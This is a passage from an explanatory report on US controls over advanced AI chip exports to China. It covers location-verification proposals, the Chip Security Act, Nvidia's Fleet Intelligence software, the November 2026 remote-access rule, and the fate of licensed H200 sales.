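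Estimates of the cost vary, but even the highest is trivial for Nvidia. IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, was for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. A demonstration on H100s used rented Google servers as landmarks, which might cost less.

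### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced a version on May 15, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House called on the government to explore location verification. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require it.

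The original Senate bill covered chips and computers in entries 3A090 and 4A090. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Companies would have had 180 days after enactment to comply. Critics called that unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the necessary key is already in its processors. If so, companies would need only new firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip), which IAPS thought could take as little as six months.

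The bill uses "mechanism" broadly. A draft on the House Rules Committee site accepts delay-based checks, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and certificates from American-headquartered companies that keep continuous control of their chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* welcomes this because companies can choose the method that suits them. The Center for AI Safety, which backs the bill, points out that data centres with no outside connection could use audits.

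Congressional leaders agreed to put a version of the bill in the annual defence bill. According to Eastland's summary, it would make the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" that can prevent diversion. The negotiators made few changes to the original bill, but Congress had not released the final text by December 4. Senator Warren says any chip leaving the country should be tagged so that officials can tell where it goes. The word "or", however, could let Commerce accept occasional inventory counts instead. A company could then comply without its chips ever reporting their location, and smugglers would have months between counts to move them.

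### Nvidia's changing position

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, Infobae reports.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a particle physicist, says Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said in technical discussions with him that of course they could do it, though they "never put anything in writing" (in translation). Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. Foster's account alone wouldn't be conclusive, because he wants the bill to pass.

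But Nvidia's own product supports him. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that in December 2025 a company official described software that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that two sources told Reuters Alphabet already did something similar with the AI chips in its own data centres. It is hard to see how rough, country-level checks on Nvidia's recent chips could be unworkable, though the association also represents other chipmakers and could fairly call the technology untested against determined smugglers.

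Nvidia's software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but it can cryptographically confirm that a chip is genuine only for Blackwell and Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). That excludes the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips involved in several of the American smuggling cases. The limit seems to be in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chips, since the researchers' demonstration worked on H100s.

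In early October, Nvidia answered a question about tracking by saying that diversion was insignificant. It then reportedly told Southeast Asian cloud companies that they had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the Fleet Intelligence software. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, so that it could verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS inspections. It also promised physical checks after delivery.

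The announcement gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. If Nvidia enforces the requirement, cloud companies should find it harder to send part of their stock to China. The requirement won't affect a shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller, because that buyer isn't a neocloud and has no reason to install anything.

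### Could a smuggler fool it?

The check depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. A smuggler could then copy it to a computer in Malaysia, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

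The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument if each chip's key takes days in a laboratory to extract, but it would fail if someone found a firmware flaw that exposed every key in the same way, at least until Nvidia fixed it.

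Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, suggests that chip checks could aim to make tampering visible, a more realistic standard than perfect security. Nuclear inspectors use seals that work this way. The standard would suit export enforcement, where a suspicious result only has to justify a visit.

### Buyers' trust and the back-door dispute

Another objection is that customers may not want American hardware that reports to an American company. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that tracking wasn't yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the claim about viability, but the risk of harm doesn't depend on how well the technology works. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might see the location check as surveillance and buy from Huawei instead, which would defeat the administration's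 aim of getting the world to build on American chips.

Supporters answer that a delay-based check reveals a chip's rough location and nothing about the data on it. According to the Center for AI Safety, companies would hold the location data under the bill and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The center rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The technical distinction is sound, but a foreign buyer still has to trust that Nvidia's firmware does only what Nvidia claims. For now, most buyers also have few alternatives to Nvidia because Huawei's output is limited.

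The most serious accusation came from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or "kill switches" and argued that both were bad ideas. Transformer links the dispute to the proposals in Congress, but the Chip Security Act requires neither back doors nor kill switches. As introduced, it probably wouldn't have covered the H20 either, because the chip falls outside entry 3A090. The regulator published no technical evidence with the summons, and Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, its suspicion shows that even a proposal to track chips can damage trust in Nvidia.

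### Locating a chip and disabling it

If a check shows that a chip has gone to China, the Chip Security Act provides no way to turn it off. Foster originally planned a bill in 2025 that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now says he will propose the second part next year, with a rule that each advanced chip must verify its licence before it connects.

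One way to do this is offline licensing, which rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists among possible ways to enforce the rules. The chip holds a licence that must be renewed after a set amount of use. This would deal with smugglers who keep chips offline, because the chips would eventually stop working without a renewal. Ansari reviews one such design, also by Petrie, that spreads up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across a chip, each of which blocks essential functions once the allowance runs out. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

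The studies Ansari surveyed included no working prototype of such a system. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The objection about trust is also much stronger when chips can be disabled. A fault in a location check might send an inspector to the wrong data centre, but a fault in a licensing system, or a stolen signing key, could shut down a hospital's computers or a whole country's cloud services. Chips already in China without these circuits would keep working.

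## Can Chinese companies rent the chips they cannot buy?

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it or having it in China. It can rent servers in a foreign data centre, send its data and code over the internet, and download the trained model. Until November 2026 American rules appeared to allow this, and several of China's largest AI developers reportedly relied on it.

### Why a rule on shipping left room for renting

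Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border. A company that rents out computing time doesn't send its customer any of these. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing was that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

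In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. That stopped a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from buying H100s. It was less clear whether the rule covered a Singaporean company that bought H100s and rented them to ByteDance, since the chips could be considered "for" either company. The rule didn't mention computing services, and much of the industry assumed that renting was legal.

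### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody publishes a total for these rentals, but the available figures suggest a large business. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He estimated that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the new capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, some of it through Oracle and Microsoft.

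An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so three gigawatts could run about two million of them. This is an upper limit, because data centres also house ordinary servers and serve customers from many countries. But two million is three times Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025, so renting could plausibly supply as much computing power as smuggling.

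Other evidence is less direct. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent in the years after the controls began, according to a JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went or who used them, and Nvidia stopped disclosing the figure in July 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* mentions allegations that ByteDance and Alibaba preferred to train their language models in Southeast Asia. The Trump administration has accused Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, and Moonshot has reportedly sought access in Europe too.

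### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many chips most countries could hold. Buyers in the 18 closest partner countries would have had largely free access. Middle-tier countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, would each have had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A customer could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

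Large data-centre operators could have applied for approval to install more. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approval, both with security conditions. "National" approval set a limit for each country, while "universal" approval let an operator build in many countries but restricted how it divided its computing power among them. A Malaysian neocloud could still have rented chips to Chinese customers, but the quotas would have limited how many it could offer them.

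Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule also introduced a control on closed model weights, which are weights the developer doesn't publish. This could have restricted some renting directly, because a Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia will usually want to bring the weights home, and weights, unlike computing time, cross a border. But the control applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than almost any model had used at the time.

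Chip companies objected strongly to the rule. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), complained that the government had produced it without formally consulting the industry, called it "poorly calibrated" and rejected the claim that most AI technology would be unaffected. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. BIS cited the burden on business and the offence to countries placed in the second tier.

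### What the May 2025 guidance left in place

The licence requirements of 2022 and 2023 remained in force. BIS also issued guidance that partly addressed renting. If a data centre planned to train AI models for a Chinese company, its chip supplier had to treat this as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that might support such uses.

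A supplier that resolved the red flag could go ahead. For example, a Malaysian data centre could train a shopping assistant for Alibaba if the supplier was satisfied that the model had no military purpose. BIS also told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 7,000 H100s.

The same guidance warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law. Some of these chips contained parts that Huawei had obtained in violation of the controls.

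### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, four days after Huang resigned from Nvidia, and it took effect on November 19. In an unusual step, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had just accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

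Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual performance scores. National Law Review works out what that means in hardware:

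| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several buildings. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them.

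The limit also applies to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the limit covers customers from other countries too, if they train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. Otherwise a Chinese developer could hire a Singaporean company to rent the chips and do the training.

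If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, even a year after installing its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. The data centre must get that licence even if it had no part in importing the chips. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn their buyers of this requirement in writing.

BIS reviews applications to rent above the limit case by case, but it presumes denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to China.

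A separate provision requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. When judging applications, it will consider how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American inspectors. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the product, the quantity and the final destination.

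Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or stop. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027.

BIS exempted data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content. For example, ByteDance could rent chips abroad to choose which TikTok videos to show users, but not to generate videos. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. However, Katten points out that in the rule's introduction, BIS says existing recommender services may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. This seems to contradict the exemption.

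### What 758 H100s can do

A cluster of 758 H100s is tiny by the standards of the leading developers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000 of them, about 130 times as many. Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than fifty years to perform that many.

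The limit is less of an obstacle for smaller models. Training a model with 100 billion weights would take about seven and a half months on 758 H100s, compared with under three weeks on ten thousand. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. Since an H800 calculates as fast as an H100, a cluster just under the limit could supply that much computing in about five months. But that would leave no capacity for the many experiments that come before a final run, and a developer that takes five months to train each model will struggle to keep up with competitors.

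The limit applies to how much computing power a company can use at once, but not for how long. It also seems to restrict training more than running finished models. Training one large model requires thousands of chips that exchange results constantly, and a group of sites linked that closely would count as one. But a company could run separate copies of a finished model in ten unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, and have more than 7,500 H100s in total. BIS might argue that distributing users' requests among the sites links them, and the published summaries leave this unclear. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run more of their finished models overseas.

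### Two layers of customer checks

Before this rule, an American seller generally had to find out only about its own customer, but now it must also find out about that customer's customers. For example, a server maker that sells H200s to a neocloud in Malaysia must obtain information about how the neocloud screens the companies that rent from it, including whether anyone from China directly or indirectly owns or controls them, and be able to show this to BIS.

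The ownership question covers more companies than the licence requirement. A company headquartered in Singapore with a large Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent should show up in the neocloud's checks, even though it doesn't trigger the requirement. BIS said it wanted to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

If the neocloud can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows the chips are going to a prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before it ships them. This gives sellers a strong reason to insist on answers and makes it harder for them to claim later that they couldn't have known who used the chips.

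The checks still depend on the neocloud's honesty, because refusing to name its customers triggers the presumption but supplying a false list may not. A Chinese developer could also rent through a front company, as smugglers do to buy servers. Renting might be easier to hide than smuggling, because there is no shipment for customs officers to open. But if BIS has an inspector available, the inspector can ask for the data centre's billing records and network logs.

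### Was renting already illegal?

BIS claims that large-scale renting has needed a licence since 2023. It considers chips to be "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company bought them or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It said companies that had broken this requirement should report themselves.

If BIS is right, many deals that companies believed to be legal were violations. A National Law Review article mocks the claim and predicts that it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. WilmerHale notes that BIS's own published advice was that computing services fell outside the regulations. It adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the agency power over cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed a new law.

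The May 2025 guidance is also awkward for BIS. It made training models for Chinese companies a red flag for weapons and military uses. If a data centre working mainly for a Chinese company had already needed a licence whatever the use, BIS would presumably have said so in the guidance.

BIS's reading is more plausible for some arrangements than for others. If a neocloud builds a data centre for ByteDance alone and ByteDance uses every chip, it is natural to say the chips are "for" ByteDance. It is harder to derive a 50 percent test from those two words, or to explain why BIS waited three years to announce it.

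WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the new rule, because part of it appears to regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS answers that it is controlling the chips, which remain subject to American law after export, and that a new use counts as a new transfer. U.S. courts may not resolve the dispute for some time, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS's actions from most ordinary judicial review.

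Congress could settle the question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it when BIS issued the rule. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill mainly about chip sales to China, also has clauses on remote access.

### Data centres inside the United States

Chinese companies can apparently still rent any number of chips located in the United States. The new requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the requirement doesn't apply to them. Other restrictions, such as those on helping foreign military intelligence, still apply.

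Oracle could install H200s in Malaysia without the new country licence because it is an American company, but it would need a licence to rent 758 of them to ByteDance there. It could rent ByteDance the same number in Texas without one.

One argument for the difference is security, since American officials can subpoena a data centre in Texas and order it to cut off a customer. But if the aim is to slow Chinese AI in general, the chips' location matters little, because a model trained in Texas works just as well in Beijing. American data centres have little spare capacity, which may limit how many Chinese customers move there.

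### What the rule may cost Nvidia

The bank UBS estimated that the rule could affect 5 to 10 percent of demand for AI computing in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Chip Curbs Could Affect Up To 10% Of AI Demand* (2026). UBS expected AI capital spending of $1.4 trillion that year, so if spending is proportional to demand, $70 billion to $140 billion would be affected. It still expected American chipmakers to lose little revenue, because other customers would buy the chips. It thought smaller cloud companies and independent Chinese AI developers had more to lose.

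Some of those losses may have begun. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by early December. Some of the delayed business could return if BIS grants licences.

Nvidia reported its quarterly results the day after BIS released the rule. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors it was "business as usual" and raised the growth forecast for the following financial year from 70 to 75 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure*. The rule mainly threatens sales to data centres outside China that have Chinese tenants, so it is of limited reassurance that Nvidia's outlook already left out data-centre revenue from China.

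Nvidia had already begun to restrict those sales. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by early November Nvidia was telling cloud companies to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China. NDTV Profit describes a slightly different test, in which Nvidia refuses to sell to companies that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. Under either version, Nvidia's limit is far looser than the government's for a large operator. A neocloud with 100,000 H100s could satisfy Nvidia while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, which is about 65 times the BIS limit.

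### Beijing's response

On November 17, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, without saying what they would be, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Trump had left for Asia on November 16, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

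The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit. A Malaysian company that wants to rent Taiwanese-made chips to a Chinese customer may now need permission from Washington, even though neither party is American. Enforcement will depend partly on whether Malaysia and the other governments cooperate, and the Commerce Department has said it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia had announced its own measure shortly before the rule came out. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that data centres there will have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much power they use, which would help officials spot chips that arrive but never run.

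## What happened when Washington allowed licensed sales?

Chinese companies could already rent chips they couldn't buy, and from late 2025 Washington let them buy some. By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to China, but six months later few had reached Chinese data centres, largely because Beijing wouldn't let them into the country.

### The H20 and the 15 percent

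In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, the chip Nvidia had cut down to fit the 2023 limits, to China. The requirement worked as a ban for about three months. In July, after Huang had met Trump, Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August Trump said that, in exchange for the licences, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. He told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down.

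The government's legal authority to collect this money was doubtful. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to strike down a harbour charge on exporters. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids BIS from charging a fee for considering a licence application. A payment made to get a licence is hard to distinguish from a fee, even if the administration calls it voluntary. In late August Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment.

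Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, partly over alleged back doors, and licensed sales had reached only about $50 million by late October. Washington's 15 percent share of that would be about $7.5 million.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. This was a much larger concession, because the H200 is an ordinary Nvidia product with more than six times the H20's processing power. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

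### The January 2026 rule

The H200 stayed on the control list and still needed a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, provided that the chip fell under two ceilings and the seller met a list of conditions.

The ceilings are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the ceilings just above that chip's figures. The halved Blackwell that Nvidia had wanted to sell in China remained excluded because its TPP would have been more than 28,000.

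BIS also capped the volume. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total that American customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had received two million H200s, Nvidia could send up to one million to China. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero, and Nvidia couldn't use this policy to sell a successor to the H800 or H20.

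The seller must certify that the exports won't delay any American order or use factory capacity that could have made similar or better chips for Americans. This is awkward for Nvidia to promise because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related processes. While Blackwells are scarce, a new H200 for China arguably takes the place of a Blackwell for an American buyer, though chips already in stock don't raise this problem.

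Chinese buyers must describe how they screen their own customers and guard their buildings. The seller must give BIS a list of any companies from China, Russia and six other places that will use the chips remotely. If the buyer is a cloud company, its customers need BIS's approval to share the weights of models they train on the chips with anyone not named in the licence. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up that rents H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. Inspections in China depend on Beijing, so BIS would have to take much of this on trust.

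Before export, a laboratory with headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale must confirm that the chips match their description. It must do the tests in the United States, but it may test a sample from each batch. The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that applications to send the same chips from abroad still face a presumption of denial. To qualify, an H200 made in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States before it is exported to China.

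The presumption of denial also remains for Chinese companies' sites outside China. ByteDance, for example, might get approval to install H200s in Beijing but would probably be refused for the same chips in Singapore. The rule gives no reason for treating the overseas site more strictly.

Lawmakers and expert witnesses criticised the policy at a House hearing the day before it took effect. They doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but warned that more American chips could greatly speed up China's AI and military programmes, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports.

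### A tariff on chips that are passing through

Routing the chips through the United States also gave the government a way to collect its 25 percent. Trump's January 14 proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, puts a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips when they enter the country. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and government. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, that leaves a narrow set of imports not meant for use in the United States.

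An importer that declares an H200's value as $30,000 would pay customs $7,500, send the chip for testing, and then export it under the BIS licence. Customs normally refunds nearly all the duty on goods that are re-exported, but the proclamation rules out refunds. The importer apparently can't avoid the duty by keeping the chip in a foreign trade zone (a site that the law treats as outside the tariff border), because BIS requires testing inside the customs territory. Nvidia or its buyer bears the cost, depending on how they set the price.

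The 15 percent deal was open to legal challenge because the Constitution bans taxes on exports, though not on imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Because customs collects the duty when the chip arrives in the United States, the government can say it is taxing an import and charging nothing for the export licence.

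In substance, the duty still looks much like an export tax. The chips enter the US only because BIS requires it, and they would be exempt if they stayed. The security finding is also odd, because the proclamation says the US depends too heavily on foreign chips but exempts the ones Americans use and taxes the ones that leave. The proclamation doesn't mention the export clause. A court might treat the duty as an export tax despite its form, but someone would have to sue, and Nvidia had lobbied for these sales.

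### From approval to delivery

News reports often run together several stages of a sale. A chip can get stuck at any of them:

| Stage | What has happened | What can still stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A seller has asked BIS to let it export a number of chips | BIS refuses |
| Approval | BIS has licensed up to that number for a named buyer | The buyer never orders |
| Order | The buyer has committed itself to buy | The seller has no stock, or withdraws |
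| Shipment | The chip has left the United States | Beijing refuses entry |
| Delivery | The chip has reached the buyer in mainland China | |

The best figures on approvals come from licence records that BIS normally keeps secret. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published them on November 19, 2026, using a power in the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*.

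That total covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists licences for Nvidia to sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and for AMD to sell 75,000 each to the ride-hailing company DiDi and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure suggests that BIS set a standard limit on how many chips each seller could sell to each buyer. The records, dated May 11, mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped".

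Officials' testimony matches the records. In late February David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but there had still been no deliveries. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said shipments had begun but the number was "very few", the Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld wrote. BIS was still approving buyers, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE.

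ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. But most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there by early November, according to two unnamed people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, those chips would need roughly 840 megawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Several big internet companies on the mainland had each received about 10,000 chips.

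Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to October 25. Financial Express cautions that the figure covers every licensed Hopper product, so some of the sales may not have been of the H200.

These figures are hard to reconcile. In late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 on China's unofficial market, or about $37,500 a chip. If Nvidia charged between $25,000 and $37,500 a chip, its $2.4 billion would represent about 65,000 to 100,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each. But at those prices, 600,000 chips would be worth at least $15 billion, and Nvidia has reported no licensed sales on that scale.

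The licence records add to the doubt. AMD's three licences for DiDi and the two subsidiaries account for 225,000 of the approved chips, which leaves Nvidia at most about 655,000 by May. If the estimate is right, nearly all of those would have to be in Hong Kong, unless BIS approved many more afterwards. American export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the chips would also have had to leave the United States after Kessler's testimony or travel without a licence. Nvidia or a distributor might still own the chips, in which case Nvidia wouldn't yet have counted the revenue. The estimate could also be too high. The sales figure is more reliable than the estimate, since Nvidia is legally answerable for what it tells investors.

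The shipments soon stopped. On November 17 Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's restrictions may be enough to explain the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stockpile that couldn't cross the border. Politics may have played a part too. Huang had just resigned, and on the same call Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chairman, said the next chief executive would have to navigate national security "very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. When Huang returned six days later, Nvidia didn't announce that sales would resume.

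### Why Beijing turned the chips away

China's government wants its companies to depend less on American technology, but it also knows they are short of computing power, so it has so far rationed the H200. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training. The total might be under 200,000, less than a quarter of what Washington had approved by May. Beijing wanted the companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

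The division makes sense as industrial policy. Chinese chips are furthest behind Nvidia's in training, which requires mature software and thousands of chips working together. Inference is less demanding in these ways, and it can give Huawei many steady customers. Beijing limits the harm to its AI developers and protects Huawei's market by admitting Nvidia chips only where domestic ones do badly.

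Chinese companies clearly want more Nvidia chips than they are allotted. By the end of October a dealer was offering an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA. Some H200s had entered through intermediaries. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. They probably would not have ordered so many if Chinese chips met their needs.

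### The case for selling older chips

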